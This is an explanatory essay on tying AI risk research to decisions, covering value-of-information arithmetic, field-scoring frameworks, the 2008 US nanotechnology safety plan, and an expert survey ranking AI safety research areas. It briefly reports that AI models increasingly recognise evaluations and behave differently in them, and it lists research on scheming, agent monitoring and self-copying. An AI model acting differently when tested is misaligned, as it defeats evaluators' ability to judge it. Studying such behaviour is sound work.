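# Tying AI risk research to regulatory and commercial decisions, and setting priorities among research areas

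## How research can inform a decision, and how priorities are set

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from laboratory tests of what a model can do to studies of how governments should respond. Many groups publish a research agenda, which lists the questions they think researchers should study. Fewer prioritise, meaning that they rank the questions by a stated rule so that some work is delayed or dropped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a common list drawn up by international contributors, and acknowledges that they do not all agree on how to order it.

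A list of important questions may not help a regulator or a company decide anything. Research is decision-relevant if at least one of its possible results would change a named decision in time. Plenty of good research fails that test, and some of it deserves funding anyway, but to apply the test a researcher has to say who would act differently, and in response to which result.

### Who decides, and about what

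Regulators decide which AI models a law covers. Some laws draw the line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators also decide when to act, and they disagree mostly about how much evidence they need first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) collects several calls to wait, including one from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would leave the rules unchanged until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence, counting theoretical prediction and scientific reasoning alongside observed harm. It also concludes from the history of internet governance, consumer products and energy policy that early opportunities to set policy matter, so waiting for better evidence is also a choice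 with drawbacks.

Companies decide whether to train a model, whether to release it, what safeguards to add and how long to delay. The hardest decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on evaluations, or standardised tests, to make highly consequential release decisions. The report also warns that test conditions differ from real use and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

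Many companies link evaluations to action through a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company or a law requires a specified response. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, including AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces new AI. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Chris Painter, expressed the common view that such tests should set the thresholds that trigger requirements for information security. A company can also make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

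Funders decide which research to pay for, but a grant reduces risk only if somebody else uses the result. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on global catastrophic risks (GCR) such as nuclear war and asteroid impact, pointed out that no single well-funded body has reducing these risks as its main aim. Many bodies share the job, each with a limited budget and other responsibilities. It is therefore too vague to say that a study serves the decisions of "policymakers."

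Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, advise anyone designing a safety test to start with the decision it will inform and the person who will use it. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to test for an attack on a reactor. The official then considers only insiders, who already know the target, so there is no need to test whether the model can help scout it from outside. The test can then focus on whether the model can help someone move between machines inside a network without triggering the usual defences. Gekker and colleagues also want the experts to agree on the threshold while they design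 the test. They regard disputes at that stage as far less damaging than disputes over the final result.

### What a study is worth

Decision theorists put a number on this. The value of information is the amount by which the expected outcome of a decision improves if the decision-maker has a study's result before choosing. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it through expected loss, the average loss over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability. In a form equivalent to theirs:

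value of information = min_d E[L(Y, d)] − E_S[ min_d E[L(Y, d) | S] ]

Here d is a choice, Y the true state of the world, L the loss and S the study's result. The first term is the lowest expected loss without the study. The second is the average of the lowest expected loss given each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. The difference is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result and choose as before.

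In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model causes a loss of 100 without safeguards. Safeguards cost 10 and prevent the entire loss. Without a study, the company should add them, because 10 is less than the expected loss of 20 from releasing the model unprotected.

Suppose the company can first run a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or harmless. The study will raise an alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 50%, and the company adds safeguards for 10. The study will give the all-clear with probability 0.68. The chance of danger then falls to about 5.9%, and the expected loss without safeguards is about 5.9, which is less than the cost of adding them, so the company leaves them out. The expected cost with the study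 is 0.32 × 10 + 0.68 × 5.9, or about 7.2. Without the study it is 10, so the company should pay at most 2.8 for the study.

The same study has a very different value if the company starts from another estimate of the danger:

| Chance of danger before the study | Lowest expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
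| 20% | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The study is most valuable when the initial chance of danger is 10%, because the two choices then have the same expected cost and a small change in the estimate would decide between them. At 50%, where uncertainty about the model is greatest, the study has no value for this decision. Even an all-clear would leave a 20% chance of danger and an expected loss of 20, so the company would add safeguards whatever the study found.

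The value of zero is specific to this study and this choice. A test that was right more than 90% of the time would have some value even if the chance of danger started at 50%. Two independent studies of the original quality would too. If both found no danger, the chance of danger would drop to 5.9% and the company could leave the safeguards out. The pair is therefore worth 1.4, although either study alone is worth nothing. Amin and colleagues illustrate the general point with a rare disease, where neither a doctor's evidence nor an AI system's is strong enough to justify treatment but the two together may be. However, a study that repeats what the decision-maker already knows adds almost nothing, even if it is very accurate.

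To inform a decision, a study must be timely as well as accurate. If the company releases the model on Monday and the result arrives on Tuesday, the study can't inform the release decision, though it may still help with a recall or with the next model. Health economists have a method for including timing when they value research on recurring decisions. In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) multiply the value of the information per patient by the number of patients whom the decision will affect, leaving out those treated before the study ends. They compare three treatments across five simulated versions of the truth. Treatment Y is best on average, with a net health benefit of 13 units, but in three of the five versions another treatment would have been better. A doctor who always knew the truth would average 15 units, so perfect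 information is worth 2 units per patient. For 100 patients a year over five years, that comes to 943 units after discounting, or about $47 million at $50,000 a unit. Research that costs more than this cannot pay for itself, while cheaper research might, depending on how much of the uncertainty it removes.

Funders can use this to rank proposals by the estimated value of the information each study is likely to produce, minus its cost, and fund the highest-ranked first. Fenwick and colleagues stress that the least certain quantity is often the wrong one to study, because resolving it may not change the decision. They also acknowledge that few decision-makers use the method. Analysts find it complex and slow, and the result can change greatly with the number of years they assume the decision will stay relevant, which they rarely justify in published studies. These problems are worse for AI,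 because companies replace their models quickly and nobody has good figures for the probabilities or the losses.

Barrett shows that the value of research can depend heavily on which risks an analysis includes. Barrett's deliberately simple model compares a programme to track and deflect asteroids with a year's food stockpile for all of humanity. When the model includes nuclear war, the stockpile has a 0.8 probability of being the more cost-effective measure, so research has a fair chance of reversing the choice. When nuclear war is excluded, asteroid tracking has a 0.999 probability of being more cost-effective, and research has almost no chance of changing the decision. I would not rely on such figures for AI, but even a rough version of the calculation identifies studies that would lead to the same action whatever their results.

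The formula also assumes that people use the result well. Amin and colleagues call the value of information an upper bound for this reason, and they show that someone who counts the same evidence twice can make a worse decision with an accurate report than without one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists more ordinary failures in evaluating AI models: testers miss a capability, readers misjudge its significance, or managers put other priorities ahead of an accurate result.

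### Evaluations for policymakers

In a short talk, *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Kevin Wei (2025), a fellow at the US think tank RAND Corporation, told researchers to begin by asking whether demonstrating an ability would lead policymakers to act. Policymakers have to care about the ability, and they need a policy tool they can use, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

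Wei then described a range of methods, in which the more realistic ones cost more. The least realistic are multiple-choice questions, followed by questions with open answers and then by long tasks that a model must complete in many steps. The most realistic is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. In the example above, a more realistic method should give a more accurate answer, but it takes more money and expert time, and a slow study may finish after the decision has been made.

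Finally, Wei wants researchers to present a score together with a concrete model of the risk, a threshold and something the official can do, because a score alone means little to an official with only a minute to spare. Wei also warns about a series of releases in which each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. An official who looks only at the latest increase may never see how much the danger has grown overall.

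Wei accepts that choosing topics this way may lead researchers to test abilities that match policymakers' existing concerns but are not the most worrying in isolation. A serious risk that no law or agency yet covers would get low priority under this rule. As a partial remedy, Wei lets researchers propose new interventions as well as use existing ones. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), the organisers' report on the next year's edition of the conference, describes a common complaint from the sessions that evaluations and other AI governance tools are not keeping pace.

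### Scoring whole areas

Value of information works best with one decision in view. A funder who must choose between whole fields faces dozens of decisions, most of them other people's, and can seldom put numbers on them all. Many funders score each field on three factors instead. Importance is how much solving the problem would help, tractability is how far extra effort would advance it, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets now. A detailed version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses the words scale and solvability for the first two factors and defines all three so that their product is the good that an extra dollar does:

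(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. Because real problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten and the scorer adds instead of multiplying. In a hypothetical example, two fields are equally important. The first spends $1 billion a year (4 points for neglectedness), and doubling that would solve 10% of its problem (6 points for tractability). The second spends $10 million a year (8 points), and doubling that would solve 1% (4 points). The second field totals 12 points and the first 10, so an extra dollar should do ten times as much good in the second, even though its problem looks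 harder.

Multiplying scores makes sense only if they are on a ratio scale, so that an area rated 4 for importance matters twice as much as one rated 2. Ratings from one to five usually don't meet this condition, and the product of several such ratings has no clear unit. Scorers must also keep the factors separate. A reviewer who rates a field as tractable because few people have tried it, and then adds marks for neglect, counts the same fact twice.

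The framework also relies on an assumption about how progress grows with effort. Let p(r) be the share of a problem that a total effort r solves, and let R be the present effort. A funder wants to know the slope p′(R), the progress that a little more effort would bring. The framework splits that slope into R × p′(R), which is tractability, and 1/R, which is neglectedness. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, tractability stays constant as the field grows, so a field with a tenth of the money offers ten times the progress per dollar. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in roughly this way but might increase at very small scales. A field that needs an expensive laboratory before anyone can learn anything would not fit this pattern. Its neglectedness would make it look attractive, even though the first million dollars would achieve nothing.

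For similar reasons, a score for a whole area is a poor guide to where the next dollar should go. The tractability score describes the effect of doubling the effort. In a $10 million field, that is an average over the next $10 million, which can hide an excellent first project followed by many weak ones. The score also doesn't show whether the field lacks money or people with a particular skill. Scores also depend on how an area is defined. As 80,000 Hours notes, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of the larger problem, and an advocate can raise a score by redrawing the field's boundaries. A funder who already has an estimate of what a particular grant would achieve should use that estimate instead of the three scores.

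80,000 Hours is wary of its own totals. It is reasonably confident in a gap of four points, which represents a hundredfold difference, but regards a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. It does not believe the scores that imply work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another.

### Measuring progress

Once a funder has chosen what to fund, someone has to check whether the work is making progress. Progress metrics can measure what goes into research (money, staff, compute), what it produces (papers, tools, finished goals) or what it changes (risk, decisions). For an uplift study, the budget and number of participants are inputs, the published result is an output, and a safeguard that a company adds because of the result is a change.

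The fullest treatment comes from climate science, where the National Research Council's *Thinking Strategically* (2005) examined how the US Climate Change Science Program could measure its own progress. It distinguished measures of process, inputs, outputs, outcomes and impacts. The committee found that measures of inputs and outputs tend to be numerical, but expected most measures of outcomes and impacts to be qualitative and to need peer review. Across its case studies, input measures were much the same for each programme, whereas measures of outputs, outcomes and impacts differed.

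Annual reports contain so many budgets and paper counts partly because these are easy to collect and compare, but they can rise for years even if the research changes no decisions. A figure can also measure the wrong thing. The National Research Council gives the example of land under dense tree canopy, which standard classifications treat as forest even after severe logging.

Showing that research changed a decision is harder, because a company that delays a release usually has several reasons and may publish none of them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) promises that each of its main lines of work, on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring, will directly inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. This makes the intended users clear, but evidence that they used the research would have to come from the companies and governments themselves, in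 the form of a threshold they moved or a safeguard they added.

### Research with no decision in view

Much exploratory research would fail the test of decision relevance at the outset. A scientist who wants to know how a model represents goals may have no regulator in mind and no result that would alter a release. The value-of-information formula handles such work badly because it requires a list of choices and a list of possible states of the world. Exploratory research is often useful because it adds to those lists, by revealing a danger that nobody had modelled or inventing a safeguard that was not previously an option. Fenwick and colleagues similarly warn that an analyst who leaves a quantity out for lack of data has in effect treated it as certain.

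80,000 Hours makes two concessions to this argument. Work on a problem that seems minor may prove useful in unexpected ways, which limits how much more pressing one problem can be than another. Trying a new area is also valuable, because a problem nobody has worked on could easily be more solvable than people think.

How far the argument applies depends on how soon companies and governments will make the important decisions. If those decisions are decades away, curiosity-driven research has time to become useful. If the main questions about a technology will be settled within a few years, a discovery that takes ten years to become useful will come too late to inform them.

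A funder who is unsure of its priorities can divide its money among several research areas. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group spread its people over several problems and ask which way the overall allocation should move, instead of sending everyone to the problem with the top score. A funder can also protect exploratory work this way, by reserving a fixed share of the budget for it, judging it on scientific quality and novelty, and setting a date by which each project's researchers must either name a decision it could affect or make a new case for continuing. This keeps the funder from spending the whole budget on urgent questions. It doesn't determine how large the share should be, and researchers can call work "exploratory" when it has simply failed to find a use, so the funder should publish the rule for this part of the budget too.

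### Five questions

Anyone who publishes, pays for or relies on research into AI risk can ask the following of it.

1. Which decision is it meant to inform, and whose decision is that?
2. What result would change the decision?
3. Will the result come in time?
4. What did the body rank lower, and by what rule?
5. How does it measure progress, and who answers for it?

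## A US nanotechnology safety plan judged to be a list of projects

Nanotechnology is the design and use of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Familiar substances can have new electrical, optical or chemical properties at the nanoscale, which is why manufacturers put tiny particles of titanium dioxide in sunscreen. These new properties also make the risks hard to predict, because tests on the ordinary substance may not show what the smaller particles do in a lung or a river.

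About 25 US federal agencies coordinate their work on nanotechnology through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In February 2008 the Initiative published its *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*, the US government's plan for studying the technology's risks. Ten months later a committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, concluded that the document was not a strategy. The dispute is a useful first case for the five questions because both sides argued in detail and federal auditors later checked the replacement plan for the same faults.

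### How officials built the plan

A working group from 18 agencies wrote the plan in three steps. The first, in 2006, listed 75 research needs in five categories. The second, an eight-page interim document in 2007, reduced them to 25, five in each category. Critics were already unhappy. David Rejeski, who led the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Wilson Center in Washington, compared the federal agenda to "a ship without a captain" in the project's *Federal Research Plan to Determine Nanotech Risks Fails to Deliver*.

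For the final step, officials collected every relevant project that the agencies had funded in fiscal year 2006 and matched each one to a category. They found 246 projects, worth $68 million:

| Category | Projects | Spending | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and measurement | 78 | $26.6 million | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Human health | 100 | $24.1 million | National Institutes of Health |
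| Environment | 49 | $12.7 million | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Exposure of people and the environment | 5 | $1.1 million | National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) |
| Risk management | 14 | $3.3 million | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EPA |

The National Nanotechnology Initiative concluded from this count that the government was supporting more safety research than anyone had identified before, and that the research was well distributed across the priority areas. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the figures, because less than 2% of the money went to measuring exposure. An agency that wants to limit what workers breathe in has to know how much they breathe in now. Better instruments would eventually help measure this, so the imbalance is less severe than it looks, but five projects on exposure is still very few.

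The first conclusion depends on what counts as safety research. In its annual budget reports, the Initiative counted only work aimed primarily at understanding risk, which came to about $38 million in 2006. For the 2008 plan, it also counted work on instruments and the parts of medical projects that tested for toxicity, which nearly doubled the total without adding any new research.

### Nine elements of a strategy

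The Initiative's coordinating office had asked for the review. The committee first set out nine elements that any risk-research strategy should contain, each with questions to answer, in the National Academies' *Elements of an Effective Nanotechnology Risk-Research Strategy*. It then compared the plan with these elements in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*.

| Element | Question | What the committee found missing |
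|---|---|---|
| Vision | What is the research ultimately for? | A picture of what scientists should understand in five or ten years, and how it would help people reduce risk |
| Goals | What must researchers achieve? | Clear goals; the 25 needs were mostly topics |
| State of the science | What do we already know about the harms and how to manage them? | A review of existing findings in each category |
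| Road map | Who will do what, and by when? | A plan of action, including the use of work by industry and other countries |
| Evaluation | How will someone measure progress? | Measures of progress |
| Review | How will new findings change the strategy? | A process for reviewing the research that agencies had funded |
| Resources | Are there enough money and people? | Any estimate of the funding, education and training required |
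| Mechanisms | Which ways of organising research will work best? | A means of steering research across agencies |
| Accountability | Who answers for progress? | Any person or organisation answerable for results |

The committee objected most to how the Initiative had used the 246 projects. Most of the projects concerned basic nanoscience or new applications and had no explicit connection to risk. The list also recorded researchers' plans for a single year but not their findings, and it left out research paid for by companies, charities and other governments. The Initiative acknowledged several of these limits but still used the list to decide where the gaps were. *Nano Safety Research Plan Questioned* (2008), a news summary from the American Institute of Physics, quotes the committee's judgment that, although many projects had high scientific value, the vast majority were "of little or no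 direct value" to people making decisions about nanotechnology's risks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reached a more favourable conclusion in April 2008, finding that most of the 2006 projects were generally consistent with the working group's priorities. Both findings can be true because the priorities were so broad. One of the 25 needs was to "understand how chemical and physical modifications affect the properties of nanomaterials," which describes a large part of materials science. A project could easily fit that description without giving a regulator any useful information.

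The National Academies committee contrasted the federal plan with a goal that Andrew Maynard and colleagues had proposed in 2006. Maynard's group wanted instruments on the market and in use by 2010 that could measure the number, surface area and mass of the airborne particles reaching a worker. Anyone could check in 2010 whether such instruments existed. The corresponding need in the federal plan was to "characterize exposures among workers," which gave no way to tell when researchers had done enough.

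Witnesses from groups that often disagree made similar complaints. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union called the document a "laundry list of ad hoc projects" that some agencies had strained to make relevant. William Kojola, an industrial hygienist at the trade union federation AFL-CIO, called it a "listing of agency projects cobbled together to look like a strategy." Terry Medley of the chemical company DuPont asked for measures of progress and noted that the Initiative had promised to update the plan without saying who had the authority to change it. In *NNI's new strategy*, a blog post for the Environmental Defense Fund, Denison thought the document read more like a strategy than the Initiative's earlier lists, but he too found key elements missing.

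### Goals, priorities and progress

The National Academies committee argued that these gaps were connected. It reasoned that setting priorities is nearly impossible without clear goals, because nobody can judge which study contributes more. Measuring progress then makes little sense, because an agency can count the studies it has finished but can't tell whether they include the important ones. The committee therefore wanted the government to choose its goals and measures first, then examine what agencies were already doing. The Initiative had instead started with a list of topics and looked for projects that matched.

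The plan did not rank its five categories, although it described measurement as generally a high priority because the other four depend on it. Within each category, shaded diagrams showed which needs deserved emphasis in the first five years, the next five and later, but the committee couldn't work out the basis for the shading. Some choices looked odd. The diagrams postponed research on alternative ways of measuring surface area by ten years, even though the plan called the subject critical, and delayed rapid screening methods by five. In earlier documents, the officials had named value of information as one of their principles for setting priorities, but the committee could find no sign of how they had applied it.

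"Nearly impossible" is a little strong. A funder can rank studies without numerical targets if it knows which decision each study would inform, as in the value-of-information method. That decision then serves as the goal, but the plan seldom said which decisions its studies would inform.

The committee conceded that research goals are hard to set because promising lines of work can fail and minor ones can turn out to matter, so it expected milestones to change. It also accepted an earlier National Research Council finding that agencies cannot judge the efficiency of research by its ultimate outcomes, such as lives saved, because those may come years later and depend on what other people do. It wanted intermediate goals instead, and cited Britain, whose government adopted 19 research objectives in 2005 after a report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. A separate advisory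 council reviewed progress two years later, and the government then published a second report on its progress on each objective. The committee praised this process but did not judge whether the British research was any better.

### Why the agencies produced a list

The committee put much of the blame on the Initiative's structure. The National Academies' *NNI and the Genesis of the EHS Strategy* explains that the Initiative funds no research, and its "budget" is the sum of what its member agencies choose to spend. The working group also had no authority over those agencies. The committee concluded that such a body could produce little more than a compilation of its members' separate agendas. Agencies also have an interest in showing that their current work is useful. When they write their own plans, they tend to ask what research they can do with their existing capabilities rather than what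 research they should do.

The same structure explains why the plan contained no estimate of resources. Spending on a project often reflected the size of an agency's budget more than the scientific need, so no one could tell from the 2006 figures whether the total was adequate. The Initiative nevertheless opposed moving money from basic nanoscience to fill gaps in the research that regulators needed, arguing that this would undercut the whole US nanotechnology effort. The committee suspected a conflict of interest, since one body was responsible for both promoting the technology and studying its dangers. It recommended considering the model of nuclear power. In 1974, Congress moved oversight of nuclear power from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also been developing the technology, to a new regulator.

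The committee did credit the officials with coordination. Programme managers from 18 agencies had compared their work and probably avoided some duplication, and agencies had begun to cite the plan when inviting research proposals.

### The Initiative's reply

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review*, dated 5 January 2009, mainly argued that the document under review was never meant to be a "strategic plan." It described a shared approach, and each agency would set its own milestones because Congress gives money and authority to agencies separately. This is a reasonable account of the law, but it also confirms the committee's point that no one was in a position to choose between one agency's research and another's.

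On accountability, the Initiative answered that the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was ultimately responsible for all federal research, including nanotechnology. But an official with such broad responsibility is unlikely to face hard questions about one unmet need among 25.

The Initiative also accused the committee of five factual errors:

- The committee had overlooked an evaluation of the science in the 2006 document, which covered all five categories.
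- It had written that the plan came out of a "federal vacuum," although officials had held workshops and a public meeting and had twice invited comments.
- It had claimed that existing projects shaped the priorities, when officials had published the priorities before the project data were available.
- It had missed a generally favourable review by the president's science advisers in July 2008.
- It had dismissed medical projects as irrelevant to risk, although the Initiative had counted only the small part of their budgets that paid for safety testing.

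The third objection is the strongest, because if the list of needs came first, the 2006 projects can't have determined it. But the committee's more serious charge was that the Initiative used those projects as evidence that agencies were meeting the needs, and that could still be true. The committee did not change its position on consultation. The published review still contains the phrase "federal vacuum" and argues that inviting public comment is different from involving outsiders in the work.

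The committee had complained that nobody explained how 75 needs became 25. The National Nanotechnology Initiative replied in an appendix that officials had placed all the original needs under broader headings, as the 2007 document explained. If so, the shorter list excluded nothing. Merging topics makes a list easier to read but doesn't show an agency which work to postpone.

Another appendix contains a much better argument. The committee wanted scientists to study how nanomaterials get into the environment and change there before studying their effects on individual organisms. The Initiative disagreed because of what regulators need when a company seeks approval for a new nanomaterial. They have little time and need toxicity results along with a rough estimate of exposure. If the toxicity tests show little hazard, they may not need a precise exposure figure. The Initiative therefore concluded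 that toxicity tests should be at least as high a priority as exposure research. The officials had begun to make this case in the 2008 plan. If they had argued for the other priorities in the same way, the committee would have had much less to criticise.

### What changed after the review

The House of Representatives had already passed a bill in 2008 that would have required a research plan with near-term goals and made a named White House official responsible for it. The chairman of the House science committee cited the review as a reason to try again in the next Congress. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy*, Rejeski called for a new start under the incoming Obama administration. His project wanted a fully funded plan directed from the top.

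The National Nanotechnology Initiative held four public workshops on its plan in 2009 and 2010, and in 2011 replaced it with the *Environmental, Health, and Safety Research Strategy*, which lists the National Academies' review among its sources. The strategy supplied several elements missing from the plan, including a vision, goals for the main categories and an evaluation of the science. It also assigned a coordinator to oversee implementation and evaluation, and offered criteria for choosing which materials to study first, based on their likely hazard and the chance of exposure. The agencies still set priorities and timelines.

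GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) assessed the new plan and two related documents against six characteristics of a good national strategy. The documents fully met two, on purpose and problem definition, and partly met the other four. GAO found that they did not rank the research needs, set targets or deadlines for meeting them, estimate the costs, or explain how agencies would be held accountable for results. The committee had found largely the same faults in 2008. An official from the coordinating office told GAO that the Initiative did not estimate costs because it did not control its members' funding.

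Some of the elements missing from the plan existed within the agencies, where the Initiative had said they should be. Six of the seven agencies that GAO examined had written down performance measures, targets or time frames, but three of the six had not collected or published the results. The FDA and NIOSH explicitly connected their research goals to the Initiative's list of needs.

Spending on research aimed primarily at risk also rose, from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, when it made up roughly 5% of all federal nanotechnology funding. The review does not explain most of the increase, because the president had already requested $76 million for 2009 when the original plan came out, ten months before the committee reported. GAO also doubted the quality of the figures. For 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed, it was unclear whether the work was mainly about risk, so the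 earlier problem of counting risk research remained.

The EPA meanwhile turned to the critics, asking the National Research Council to develop a research strategy and then monitor how well agencies carried it out, according to Bergeson's *NRC Publishes A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects* (2012). The council's *A Research Strategy for Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2012) set short-term and long-term priorities and estimated the resources needed. The council followed up with *Research Progress on Environmental, Health, and Safety Aspects of Engineered Nanomaterials* (2013). Its committee, which included Denison and scientists from DuPont and BASF, acknowledged more funding, more publications and some progress in understanding the risks. But it found that research was not keeping up with new uses of the technology, and that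 the implications for consumers, workers and ecosystems remained uncertain.

The criticism therefore improved the written plan and may have influenced what some agencies studied. It is unclear whether it changed any regulatory decision. GAO's audit covered funding, the materials under study, collaboration and the contents of the plans, but not what regulators did with the results. To demonstrate an effect, someone would have to trace a decision about a particular nanomaterial to a study that an agency funded because its priorities had changed.

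### How far the precedent applies to AI

A coordinating body with no budget will have trouble ranking its members' research, whatever the field. In other respects, planning safety research was easier for nanotechnology than it is for AI. Regulators already reviewed many new chemicals and medicines before sale, so researchers had obvious decisions to inform, whereas AI companies make many of the important release decisions themselves. The 2008 plan scheduled research over more than ten years, during which an AI company will replace its models many times. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a safety evaluation, a problem that does not arise when testing nanoparticles for toxicity.

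## Ranking AI safety research areas by expert scores

The US nanotechnology plan did not rank its categories of research. For AI, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank the research areas of a whole field in *Expert Survey*. They asked specialists to score 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure, then multiplied the scores to produce the ranking. Several earlier reviews had mapped the field, but none had explicitly ranked its areas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the results in May 2025.

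### How the survey worked

The team grouped the 105 areas into 20 categories, starting from a 2024 review of open problems in language-model safety and revising the list with about 15 experts. They left out policy and governance. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers the team had chosen as examples of each area. Of those invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew best and rated areas within them. This produced 546 assessments, or about ten per person and five per area. Roughly half of those who described their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

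For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying problems.

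An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. These were the top five:

| Rank | Research area | Importance (answers) | Tractability (answers) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
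| 3 | Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The mathematical theory of deep learning received the lowest scores. The study of how training algorithms search for good solutions came last, with 4.67. Unlike the nanotechnology plan, the survey therefore gives a funder a list of work to postpone and the rule used to select it.

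O'Brien and colleagues also reported that eight areas were highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Their table has nine:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain and the development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
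| Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing (running models inside protected hardware) | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
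| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

The summary describes all eight as either security engineering or work on understanding models. That fits every row except the last, which is probably the extra one. "Not tractable" is also too strong for most of these areas, because only two score below the neutral 3. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such areas need larger programmes over several years. This is plausible for security engineering, but they did not ask respondents what a larger budget would achieve.

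### How much one answer matters

The importance score of the top area rests on three answers, all of them 5. If one person had answered 4, its promise would have dropped to about 19.8 and the area would have come third. Similar changes elsewhere have these effects:

| Research area | Change to one importance answer | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities (3 answers) | 5 becomes 4 | 21.25 → 19.83 | 1 → 3 |
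| Forecasting new abilities (3 answers) | 5 becomes 3 | 21.25 → 18.42 | 1 → 6 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations (3 answers) | 4 becomes 5 | 20.22 → 21.67 | 2 → 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations (3 answers) | one answer falls by 1 | 20.22 → 18.78 | 2 → 5 |
| Detecting hidden abilities (16 answers) | one answer falls by 1 | 18.59 → 18.33 | 6 → 7 |

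More ratings make a score more precise, but not enough to settle the order near the top. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, and they agreed unusually closely. If those nine were a random sample of experts, the rough margin of error would still run from about 17 to 22.5, a range that includes the scores of the areas ranked first and sixteenth.

The nine were not a random sample. People rated the fields they had chosen, so the scores for different areas come from different groups, and some groups may be more generous or more attached to their subject. Three of the top five areas belong to a single category, and no more than four people answered any question about them. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions. Most researchers can be expected to think that something in their own field deserves money, so this is a weaker signal than O'Brien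 and colleagues take it to be.

The published shortlist of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. Every area on it should have averaged at least 4 on both questions, but it includes emergent behaviour among interacting AI agents (3.86 for tractability) and work on how language models reason (3.50). It also omits two areas that met the standard, one on transparency and communication protocols and the other on aligning AI with a plurality of values.

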